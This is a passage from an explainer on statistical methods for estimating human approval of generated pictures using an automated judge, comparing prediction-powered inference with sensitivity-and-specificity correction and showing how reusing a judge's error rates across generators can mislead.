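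Suppose people accept 62% of the sample, while the judge passes 73% of the sample and 70% of 1,000 other pictures. The pictures in the sample seem slightly better than usual. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 62% + 0.5 × (70% − 73%) = 60.5%. The judge's leniency doesn't bias the estimate, because it raises both of the judge's pass rates.

The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a useless judge, λ is about 0 and the human estimate barely changes. With the judge and the numbers of pictures above, the three approaches compare as follows.

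| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| The 200 human ratings alone | ±7 points |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±12 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6 points |

The correction is worse here than ignoring the judge. Prediction-powered inference is better, but not by much. When the judge scores a very large number of pictures, the method makes an estimate from n human ratings about as precise as one from n / (1 − r²) human ratings alone, where r is the judge's correlation with human ratings. At r = 0.56, 100 human ratings give the precision of about 146, and at r = 0.8, about 278.

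Tests on text suggest that small human samples can be useful but leave some uncertainty. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), prediction-powered inference was used to rank models on a set of hard science questions, with correct labels for only 5% of items. The resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.77 with the true one, but the interval for that correlation ran from 0.45 to 0.89. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies the method to about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people only 68% of the time, and the paper proposes using it only for comparisons where a classifier predicts that it will agree with them.

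#### Reusing old error rates

Lee and colleagues show that the correction with sensitivity and specificity stays valid when the human-checked pictures are better or worse on average than the new ones, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case. A judge's error rates can therefore be measured once and reused for other generators only if they are the same for those generators' pictures.

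Fiedler shows that correcting a judge's results with error rates measured on a different generator can make a comparison worse. Suppose the judge above is measured on generator A, where 60% of the pictures fit. Only 55% of generator B's pictures fit, but its mistakes are subtler, so the judge rejects only 40% of the bad ones. The judge then passes 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 76.5% of B's pictures, compared with 70% of A's. Correcting B's pass rate with A's error rates gives (0.765 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 73%, while A's corrected rate is 60%. The correction therefore increases the worse generator's lead from 6.5 points to 13.

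Something similar happened with real judges of text. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a Youden's J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09, barely better than guessing, for answers by Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected result confidently favoured the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the models' J values with its uncertainty, before using shared error rates. This requires some human labels for every model, so sharing error rates saves less labelling.

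The same problem is likely with pictures. A weak generator may draw a dog instead of a cat, which almost any judge will notice, while a strong one may draw the cat but get a detail wrong, such as the colour of its paws. If people have checked the judge only on the weak generator's pictures, the correction will be least accurate for the pictures whose mistakes are hardest to see.
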